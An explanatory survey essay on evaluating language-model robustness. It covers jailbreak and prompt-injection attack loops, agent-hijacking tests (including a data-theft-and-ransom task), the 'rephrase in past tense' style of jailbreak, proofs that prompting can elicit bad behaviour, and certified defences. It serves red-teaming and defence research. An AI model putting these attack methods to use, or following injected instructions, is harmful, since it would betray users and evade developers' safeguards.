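# Can better evaluation benchmarks, without new defences, protect language models from adversarial inputs?

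## How an evaluation could make a language model harder to attack

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in response to text. Its developers train it to follow certain rules, such as refusing to help with weapons, or following the user's instructions and ignoring a stranger's. Some people search for wording that makes the model break these rules, either by hand or with a program that tries thousands of variants. Inputs found this way are called adversarially optimised inputs. Developers and researchers measure a model's resistance to them with evaluations, in which they attack the model and count how often the attacks succeed. Many researchers think these evaluations are poor. It is less settled whether better ones would make models safer without new defences.

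### Searching for an input that works

*Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (Freeman, Culp and colleagues, 2023) gives a harmless example, in which researchers tried to make models get one-digit additions wrong. They asked one language model to write an argument for a false sum, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and put that argument before the question when they asked a second model. They kept the argument if the second model gave the false answer, and replaced it with a new one if the model answered correctly. This simple procedure found arguments that misled every model they tried, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were leading systems at the time. Getting a model to give one particular wrong number was almost as easy as getting any wrong number, and larger versions of PaLM 2 did not appear to resist better than smaller ones.

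Models that reason step by step before they answer have a similar weakness. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) used an automated search to test short, irrelevant remarks on a cheap model, then tried the ones that worked on stronger models. A remark about how much cats sleep, added to a maths problem, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Errors were still rare. Three such additions raised the error rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 from 1.5% to 4.5%, according to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*.

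Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most attacks of this sort as one loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the model's responses, keeps the best candidates and uses them to guide the next round. The proposals can come from a program that mutates earlier candidates, a second language model that learns from its own successes, or a person. An attacker who has the model's internal parameters can also use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used gradients to find short strings of words that made a classifier label favourable reviews as negative, whatever the review said. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable against current language models and recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

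An attack is trivial to score if its goal is to make the model get a sum wrong, but it is much harder to decide whether a page of chemistry would really help a poisoner. Researchers usually leave that to a judge, a model or classifier that decides whether an output counts as a successful attack. The search for attacks also needs limits. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, such as whether they can see the model's parameters or only its replies. An attack budget limits the queries, computing, time or money they may use.

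### What the tests measure

Most of this work concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something its developer forbids. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for the user, and the model follows them against the user's intent. Prompt injections matter most for agents, which are models with tools for sending messages, running programs or deleting files.

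For both kinds, the usual measure is the attack success rate. This can be the share of all attempts that succeeded or the share of target requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, and the rate means little without knowing which. The two can differ widely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used prompt injection to try to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% when the attacker could try 25 times.

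The choice of attacks matters at least as much. A static benchmark tests every model with the same fixed set of prompts or attacks. A current example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models whose parameters anyone can download. It used 264 prompts across eleven kinds of hazard, both in their plain form and rewritten with jailbreak techniques already in circulation. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% on the rewritten ones. Because the benchmark deliberately includes only known techniques, it is useful for comparing models but much less useful for predicting what an attacker who studies a particular model could do.

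An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both kinds of attack. It used AgentDojo, a public test environment from ETH Zurich in which an agent handles simulated email, travel bookings and bank accounts. The strongest attack available at the start succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

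The higher figure is closer to worst-case robustness, which is how well a model withstands the strongest attack the threat model allows. Even 81% is only what one team achieved, and a better team might have achieved more.

### Three claims about better tests

CAISI did not change the agent between the two measurements, so it added no defence. A defence is a change to the model or the system around it that is meant to make attacks fail, such as further training, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a restriction on what the agent may do. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) likewise treat attacks as a way to estimate a model's robustness and defences as a way to raise it. Evaluation reform, then, means changing how people test and report robustness without changing the model or its safeguards.

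Someone who says that reform would protect models could mean any of three things:

- The strong claim is that better tests lower the vulnerability of an unchanged system.
- The middle claim is that better tests lead to robustness by showing which defences work, so that developers adopt those and drop the rest.
- The weak claim is that better tests only report vulnerability accurately.

Taken literally, the strong claim is very hard to believe. CAISI's agent was as easy to hijack before the new attacks existed as it was afterwards; only the estimate changed. A customer who hears of the 81% estimate and stops letting the agent read strangers' email is safer because they have restricted what the system does, which is a defence.

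If a test has any direct effect on the security of an unchanged system, that effect may well be harmful, because a stronger test also contains better attacks that others could use. People who run tests take this risk seriously. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts and the code that produces them. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in breaking AI agents, explains that it judged 95 successful attacks on one openly available model safe to publish because none of them worked on any model with private parameters.

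The main disagreement is over the middle claim, which holds only if at least one available defence works reasonably well and the improved test can identify it. Reforming the evaluation can meet only the second condition.

### From a test result to a safer system

An evaluation result improves safety only if somebody acts on it. Choosing among existing defences is the kind of action that best fits the middle claim. A developer with several filters or training methods can attack each of them hard and keep the one that holds up, without inventing a new one. The developer still has to put that defence into the product and accept its drawbacks, a common one being over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. At least one of the available defences must also be strong enough to be worth using. Nasr and colleagues wholly or substantially broke all twelve of the published defences they attacked,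 so a developer choosing among those twelve would have learned mostly which ones to avoid.

Tests also produce successful attacks that developers can use to patch a filter or for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Gray Swan released its scenarios and judging system so that laboratories could test defences on them, and gave the full record of its contest to the UK institute and to CAISI. None of this changes a model until a developer retrains it or updates its filter. Strictly speaking, that retraining is itself a defence, though an old one, so this route fits the description "without new defences" less well than choosing among existing defences does.

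In the arithmetic experiment, Freeman and colleagues collected arguments that misled models, then used them to fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards wanted outputs and penalises others, in this case wrong sums. The model became harder to mislead but never fully robust. Its performance on attacks outside the training set differed little whether they trained it on 500 examples or 30,000. At least on this small problem, collecting more attacks of the same kind did not obviously improve the defence.

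Training a model on test material can also raise its score more than its robustness. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train a system to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, even when the underlying request is harmless. Three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. They list such refusals as one possible explanation, along with genuine robustness, errors by the judge and the models' failure to understand the rewritten prompts. Nasr and colleagues want every evaluation to include strong attacks, but they say nobody should treat those attacks as the target a defence has to meet.

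A developer can instead use a result to decide whether to release a model. The model may stay as vulnerable as it was, but the decision can change who can reach it. For that to happen, someone with authority has to delay the release, limit it to certain customers or send the model back for more work. They also have to decide how much vulnerability is too much, and a single percentage is a poor basis for that decision. CAISI's average of 57% covered tasks as different as sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient and stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks aimed at stealing data had a low success rate, but CAISI still argued for taking them seriously because a success would do so much damage.

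Outside pressure can push a developer to act when it otherwise would not. Buyers can compare scores before signing a contract, a rival can advertise a better score, and a regulator can require a test by law. Maple and colleagues list deployment decisions, risk management and emerging governance requirements among the purposes of jailbreak benchmarks. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, reports that many organisations cite the lack of strong security standards as a reason to delay or abandon the use of AI agents. This suggests that buyers care about security, but it is much weaker evidence that testing would push developers towards real security, since the same buyers might be just as reassured by a good mark on an easy test. The pressure works only if the buyer is willing to walk away or the regulator enforces the rule, and the developer then retrains the model, restricts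 it or holds it back.

### Who argues for reform, and who doubts it

The reformers want different things. Schwinn and colleagues ask for simpler objectives, reproducible experiments on open models and shared leaderboards. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ask for larger datasets, standard settings and better-checked judges, arguing that noise in present tests can make it impossible to compare defences fairly. Nasr and colleagues want adaptive attackers with large budgets, and the survey *SoK* (2026) contains a scheme for scoring attacks, defences and judges on several measures besides attack success rate. The main doubters are Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the security problems of language models are so hard to define, solve and evaluate that progress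 on them is increasingly difficult to track. They recommend work on narrow, formal sub-problems so that researchers can measure progress there. The groups overlap, since Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both the Nasr and the Rando papers, and Leo Schwinn also co-wrote Beyer's.

The reformers defend some version of the middle claim. Nasr and colleagues state it most directly, hoping that a higher standard of evaluation will make reliable defences more likely. Schwinn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the past decade, and blame much of its lack of progress on researchers who chased benchmark numbers without rigorous tests. None of the reformers defends the strong claim that testing protects a model nobody changes. Neither does CAISI, which says that agent security needs both defensive measures and evaluations to check that they work.

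Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, against their own case, that machine learning has often advanced despite bad metrics, and that image generation improved rapidly while researchers were criticising its standard measures as biased. The comparison is limited because an image generator counts as better if it improves on average, whereas a defence that stops most attacks may still fail against a single attacker who searches for one it misses.

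## What a test can and cannot prove about worst-case inputs

To make models safer by picking out good defences, better tests must distinguish a defence that stops attackers from one that only stopped the attacks someone tried. This is difficult because worst-case robustness depends on every input an attacker could use, and a test covers only some of them.

### The largest change an attacker can cause

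Schwinn and colleagues define robustness by the largest change in a model's output that an attacker can cause within the threat model. For an input x, they write this quantity as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

Here f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. A large δ* means the model is vulnerable. In the simplest version for jailbreaks, d is 1 if the model switches from refusing to complying and 0 otherwise, so δ* is 1 if even one permitted input causes that switch.

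In most practical cases this maximum is NP-hard to compute, so in effect nobody has an efficient method for large models. Researchers therefore try to bound it from above and below. An attack gives a lower bound, since the worst case is at least as bad as the damage the attack caused. A certificate, a mathematical proof about every permitted input, gives an upper bound.

If every attack in a benchmark fails, the benchmark gives a lower bound of zero on how badly the model can fail. That result is consistent with both a perfectly robust model and one that fails completely on an input nobody tried. One successful attack establishes more about the worst case than any number of failed attacks, because it shows that the model can fail.

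The lower bound can also be far too low because the tester used a weak attack. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) put a filter against improbable-looking text in front of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and attacked the combined system with 50 harmful requests. A search aimed only at the model succeeded on 8% of the requests. The same search aimed at both the model and the filter succeeded on 88%, and on 99.3% when it ran for up to five times as many steps. A developer who had run only the first search would have thought the filter very good. Chen and colleagues add that such a filter may still be useful in practice, since most real attackers know much less about a system than they did.

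They had less success against defences that randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it. Between 62% and 88% of the responses were still refusals after their attack. They doubt these figures and expect the true robustness to be quite low, because although randomness makes a successful attack harder to find, an attacker who can add twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) has enough room to make a harmful request look safe to a detector.

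### What 300 failed attacks are worth

Suppose a tester draws 300 attack prompts at random from a large collection, tries each one once, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 1% per attempt.

An attack success rate of 1% gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a success. The trials must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of the same ten requests provide less information than 300 separate requests.

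Even this calculation understates the risk, because it assumes that the attacker draws prompts from the same collection as the tester. Suppose that one prompt in a million works. The tester's 300 draws have about a 0.03% chance of including one. An attacker who scores the model's replies and builds on the most promising prompts may find one much sooner, and can then reuse it. The tester's bound is still correct for the collection, but it does not limit what this attacker can achieve. CAISI's agent, for instance, resisted existing attacks far better than new ones developed against it.

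Some researchers now state this limit openly. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence that transforms the user's prompt according to a rule before the model reads it. The paper distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defence, attackers who know that some defence is active, and attackers who know the exact rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test only the first kind, and the paper claims no robustness against the third. Developers choosing between defences therefore lack the most important measurement, which is how well the defence withstands an attacker who knows the rule.

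### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A clean test contains more information than its count of zero failures. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They measure this probability for every query in a small test and use the highest values to estimate the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

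Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. The method relies on this pattern. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it, so a test of 1,000 queries can give an estimate for the worst query among 100,000.

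The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, tested this forecasting method on the company's Claude models, using automatically written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole range of queries. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer.

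A tenfold error in estimating the worst query's elicitation probability greatly changes the estimated risk. If someone sends that query 500 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 5% if the elicitation probability is 0.01%, 39% if it is 0.1%, and 99% if it is 1%. A forecast of 0.1% that might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction is a useful warning, but a developer could hardly base a release decision on it alone.

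Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and their simulated attackers do not adapt. Their method therefore seems better suited to accidents and casual misuse by large numbers of people than to one determined attacker. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, whereas deployed models handle billions of queries. The alternative is to search for failures directly, but they point out that a search can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

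### Proofs that a bad input exists

For some kinds of model, mathematics can show that a successful attack exists even if no test has found one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives to each possible text. P₋ is the badly behaved source and P₊ is the well-behaved one. The weight α is the bad source's share of P before anyone types a prompt, and safety training can make α extremely small.

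A prompt changes the weights on the two sources much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If a user enters a sentence that the bad source is far more likely to produce than the good one, the model becomes more likely to continue as the bad source would. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are. After enough of these sentences, the bad source dominates, however small its initial weight α was.

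Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The small number ε specifies how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the bad source. Reducing α helps little because it appears only inside a logarithm. If β is 5, making the bad source a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences to the prompt. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues found plausible values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives a prompt of between one and seven sentences.

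Some common safeguards make the required prompt longer without ruling it out. If the developer puts a fixed safety instruction before the user's text, the required length grows in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system generates n answers and picks the best behaved, the required length grows only with the logarithm of n. Wolf and colleagues also found that training a model on human feedback made its β about five times larger than before. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger on purpose.

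The proof depends on several assumptions. The weight α must be above zero, so the proof does not apply to a behaviour that training has removed entirely. The bad source must keep behaving badly whatever the prompt, and the two sources must remain distinguishable as the text gets longer. Every sentence must also have a true score for how good or bad it is, which Wolf and colleagues admit is a simplification.

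The theorem does not show that an attacker can find the prompt. The proof constructs it by sampling from the bad source, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly as a substitute, and prompts from it did mislead the original. But they tested traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes. That is enough for a failure if the sentence is hostile, but a page of dangerous chemistry is useful to an attacker only if it is correct throughout. The theorem also covers only models whose parameters stay fixed and whose protection comes from training and prompts, so it excludes methods that steer the model's internal state while it runs. Even a limit on prompt length could help in theory. The result does justify distrusting a clean test record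 when training is a model's only protection.

A newer proof concerns defences that rewrite the prompt before the model sees it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) show that such a defence cannot make every output safe if it both preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, but they also prove parallel results without this assumption. They state that the theorem leaves room for safety training, changes to the model's architecture and defences that give up some usefulness. Like Wolf's, the result rules out a complete guarantee for one class of defence, and it does not show how hard a particular defence is to beat.

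### Defences designed so that a proof is possible

Certificates supply the missing upper bound, but researchers usually cannot calculate one for an ordinary model. They have to design the defence so that the proof works. The clearest example is erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues designed against attackers who add text to a harmful request (*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, 2023).

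In its simplest form, the defence handles text added to the end of a prompt. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a set limit. A filter then labels the full prompt and each shortened version as harmful or safe. If it labels any of them harmful, the system treats the prompt as harmful. Suppose an attacker adds fifteen tokens to the end of a harmful request and the limit is twenty. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack must fail, whichever fifteen tokens the attacker chose.

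The guarantee is therefore exactly as good as the filter is on plain harmful requests, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate it without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, they certified 92% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and the system labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly at a limit of twenty tokens. A small classifier they trained on AdvBench requests and safe prompts scored 100% and 98%.

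Unlike the 300 failed attacks, this simple test on ordinary prompts does support a conclusion about the worst case, but only because the defence includes the deletion step. The same 92% for a filter without that step would not show how well it resists attacks.

The proof also covers only added tokens, so it doesn't apply if an attacker rephrases the request or splits it into innocent-looking questions. The number of checks rises steeply as the attacker gets more freedom. For a 100-token prompt and a limit of 20 added tokens, text added at the end requires 21 checks, while a single block inserted anywhere requires around 2,000. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, even a limit of three requires about 167,000. Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but those lose the guarantee.

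Other certificates use randomness. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses to the altered versions, on the theory that small changes to an attack's text can break it. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. For two well-known kinds of attack, the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed instead of dropping to zero. The paper assumes only that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from data. The new guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on how existing attacks behave, and an attacker could look for one that survives random changes better.

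Chen and colleagues avoid assumptions about the attack, so their guarantees cover only small changes to the input. For a harmful-request detector based on GPT-4o that randomly alters its input, they could prove robustness to changes in about two tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could only change tokens in an added section. For larger changes, the only evidence of robustness is that attacks mostly failed, and Chen and colleagues themselves distrust that evidence. Schwinn and colleagues expect the gap between the robustness estimated from attacks and the robustness that can be proved to remain a major problem for language models, because the models are so large and language is so varied.

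### Why language models are harder to test

To use Schwinn's formula, somebody has to specify how to measure damage and which inputs to allow, and then find the allowed input that does the most damage. Rando and colleagues argue that each of these steps was much easier for image classifiers. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Under a typical threat model, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and a program could search efficiently for the worst change. They point out that even this simplified problem is still largely unsolved.

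There is no agreed measure of the damage from jailbreaks because "harmful" has no formal definition. Many judge models count any response that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the response is harmless, and attackers can sometimes fool the judge. Non-expert humans are of limited help because they often cannot tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

The permitted inputs are just as hard to specify. A small change to a picture of a cat should not change its label, so it makes sense to limit the size of the change. A language model should never give out certain information whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Under some threat models, the attacker can even retrain the model. A user can also paste in harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. The output is harmful but reveals no new weakness, and researchers have no agreed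 rule for excluding such cases.

Searching for the worst-case input is harder too. Text changes in discrete steps, which makes gradients much less useful, and Rando and colleagues say people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. A developer therefore cannot simply run a program to produce a strong attack against a new defence. Most defences train the model to respond to known attacks, add a separate classifier or randomly change the input, and Rando and colleagues say none of these provides a calculable level of security.

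Companies add to the problem by updating their models without notice, so a second team may be testing a different system. Testers also have to check that a defence has not made the model useless, since a model that refuses every request would stop every jailbreak. For an image classifier, measuring accuracy on a fixed set of images was enough to check this. But people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks, which no single test covers.

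Testing for prompt injection avoids some of these difficulties. A tester can check whether an agent sent an unauthorised email, for example, without needing a judge. But the attacker can still write almost anything, the tester often cannot see the agent's intermediate steps, and realistic test environments take a lot of work to extend.

Rando and colleagues record several objections to their pessimism:

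- The field may look stuck because it has finally moved from toy problems to real security. They accept this as a possible reading.
- Jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than errors in image classification, since some outputs are wrong in every context. They reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless questions and assemble the answers.
- Several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. They agree that this has protected users, but fear that complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly.
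- Newer models do seem harder to attack than older ones. They think this may well be true of average attacks, but see barely any improvement in the worst case.

The last of these disagreements matters most for evaluation reform. A static benchmark can show that models have improved on average but miss that they haven't improved in the worst case. A developer who relied on it would see progress every year and might still release models that a skilled attacker can break.

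### Testing smaller problems with known answers

Schwinn and colleagues make a proposal that works as a reply to Rando and colleagues, though the two groups wrote at the same time and it was not meant as one. They want researchers to work on narrow problems where success is easy to recognise, instead of trying to measure the whole of safety in every paper. They suggest, for example, testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs. A program can detect slurs far more reliably than it can judge whether instructions are dangerous.

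They also want separate scores for separate harms. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, yet some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low overall score then mixes a design choice with a weakness under attack.

One proposed test uses a model that hides a key and reveals it only when the input contains a secret trigger. The experimenters planted the trigger, so they know a successful input exists, and if an attack fails to find one, the attack is at fault. This restores a check that worked well for image classifiers. An attacker with no limits could always fool a classifier, for instance by replacing the picture, so if a defence survived, that was a sign of a faulty test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so without a planted trigger, testers cannot easily tell whether the model is robust or the search is weak.

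Such experiments would improve attacks, and better attacks would raise the lower bound on other models too. The experiments would not directly show whether any commercial model is safe. Schwinn and colleagues accept this and call their proposal complementary to broader tests. For commercial systems, they suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for guaranteed periods, and perhaps provide models with hidden keys. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that many outsiders would retest published defences, because of the cost.

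A major objection to simple tests is that they could draw research away from real attacks. A real attacker faces input filters, output filters and monitoring of user behaviour as well as the model, and may exploit the connections between these parts. People found they could jailbreak most leading models at the time by rephrasing a forbidden request politely or in the past tense, which automated attacks had not revealed. A narrow benchmark could easily have missed this too. Attacks on agents raise the same worry, because researchers have to discover many of the threats before they can define them formally.

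Schwinn and colleagues consider that models may change so fast that results on small, open ones become obsolete or only repeat what companies have already learned in private. More hopefully, language gives defenders an option that images did not, because filters can classify a request or an answer by its meaning. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong experimental results for such filters.

Rando and colleagues make a similar call for formal sub-problems, but only for scientific work. They say researchers writing about real-world security have a different purpose and should say so, because showing that an attack works can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm precisely. The two groups differ mostly in their expectations, as Schwinn and colleagues see a chance to avoid the mistakes of the past decade, while Rando and colleagues warn that another decade may produce little. Neither group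 has shown that success on the narrow problems would carry over to defence against real attackers, and the shared proposal's value for security depends on that.

### When the score becomes the target

Any of these tests can lose its value once developers try to improve their results on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

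Rando and colleagues describe a case in which this can happen without any dishonesty. A developer adds an output filter that works much like the benchmark's judge. Suppose both recognise the same 90% of harmful answers. The filter removes every answer the judge would have counted, so the measured attack success rate falls to zero. The other 10% still reach the user, and the benchmark does not detect them.

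Published attacks can become targets in the same way. In 2023, researchers found that attacks developed on open models also worked on the largest private ones, and some companies soon updated their models to resist those attacks. Schwinn and colleagues say it is still unclear whether these undisclosed changes made the models fundamentally more robust or merely obscured the weakness. Repeating the original test cannot show which happened, because the companies had already seen the attacks.

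Adaptive attacks are harder to game, since the tester changes the attack when the developer changes the defence. A certificate is even harder to game in one respect, because it already covers every attack in its threat model. But a filter that flagged every prompt as harmful would earn a certified score of 100% under erase-and-check, so Kumar and colleagues also report how many safe prompts the system labels correctly. Developers could also favour threat models that allow a proof, such as a few added tokens, even if attackers mostly rephrase their requests.

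## Image classifiers after their evaluations were reformed

Computer vision has the longest record of evaluation reform. From 2017, researchers retested published defences for image classifiers, wrote guidelines for testing them, and built a standard attack and a public leaderboard. Robustness scores rose over the same years, and the question is how much of that rise the better tests caused.

### A task with a clear definition of success

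An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of this research used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. The attacker changes a picture slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Under the most common threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier but can change each pixel by at most 8/255. The picture should still show the same object, so any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

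The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly, so a weak attack makes the score too high.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It calculates which small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, makes that change, and moves any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed amount back to the limit. It repeats these steps many times. This works reliably on undefended classifiers. Many of the defences that later failed had disrupted this search without removing the classifier's underlying errors.

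### Three rounds of retests

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label altered images correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject those images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten with attacks tailored to each. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who ignored the detector.

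One detection method added an extra class for altered images to the classifier. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the classifier with the extra class. The attack succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than before.

Most of the seven papers followed none of the precautions that Carlini and Wagner recommend. They relied on weak attacks, or tested only on handwritten digits, where defences often look better than they do on colour photographs. They also failed to show that the detector could withstand an attacker who knew about it.

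Even an expert's first tailored attack can be too weak. Another of the ten detectors ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the results varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They found that the attack's search used a badly scaled objective, and after they replaced it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken, because colour images needed about five times as much distortion as before, although people still could not see it.

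A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partially.

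One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier normally but calculated the gradients as if the encoding were smooth. Accuracy under attack fell from the claimed 50% to zero. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its inventors considered an attack over a larger range of random choices computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over many random choices and reduced the accuracy to zero.

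The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. In the stronger one, Madry and colleagues used projected gradient descent throughout training to alter images so that they would fool the network, and trained it to label the altered images correctly. The network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when attacks could change them by about the usual limit, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the defence.

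The inventors of thermometer encoding had also combined it with adversarial training and claimed 80% accuracy. Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. They had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one. Adversarial training uses an attack to generate its training examples, so a better attack can directly improve the defence as well as the test.

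Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Code also became easier to get. Carlini and Wagner could not get it for seven of the ten detectors they examined, whereas Tramèr and colleagues got it for all thirteen of the defences they examined.

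Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences, which came from recent papers at three leading conferences. Most of the defences added no robustness over a baseline model. Many inventors had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that broke somebody else's, without adjusting it to their own. Others had designed attacks that pursued a goal that did not correspond to a wrong label, so even a perfect search could have failed to produce one. Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical". They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

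They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. They also accept that some of the ideas may have merit. But the published claims were badly wrong even though adaptive testing had become nearly universal. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three retests, which suggests that reliable testing depended on a few unusually skilled attackers.

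### Guidelines and a standard attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published guidelines for testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, between the second and third retests. They ask inventors to state a threat model precise enough that an experiment could refute their claim, to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. They also ask inventors to release their code and trained models; in the 2018 retest, rebuilding the defences had taken five times as long as attacking them.

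The guidelines also include simple checks for a faulty attack. Inventors of a defence should confirm that an attack succeeds when it can change the picture without limit, and that it succeeds more often when it can make larger changes.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences would probably pass every item, and some of the strongest known defences, including Madry's, did not. Researchers have misused such lists before. Athalye and colleagues had described five signs of obfuscated gradients and said these might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it nevertheless became a trend to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the signs cannot support a conclusive test.

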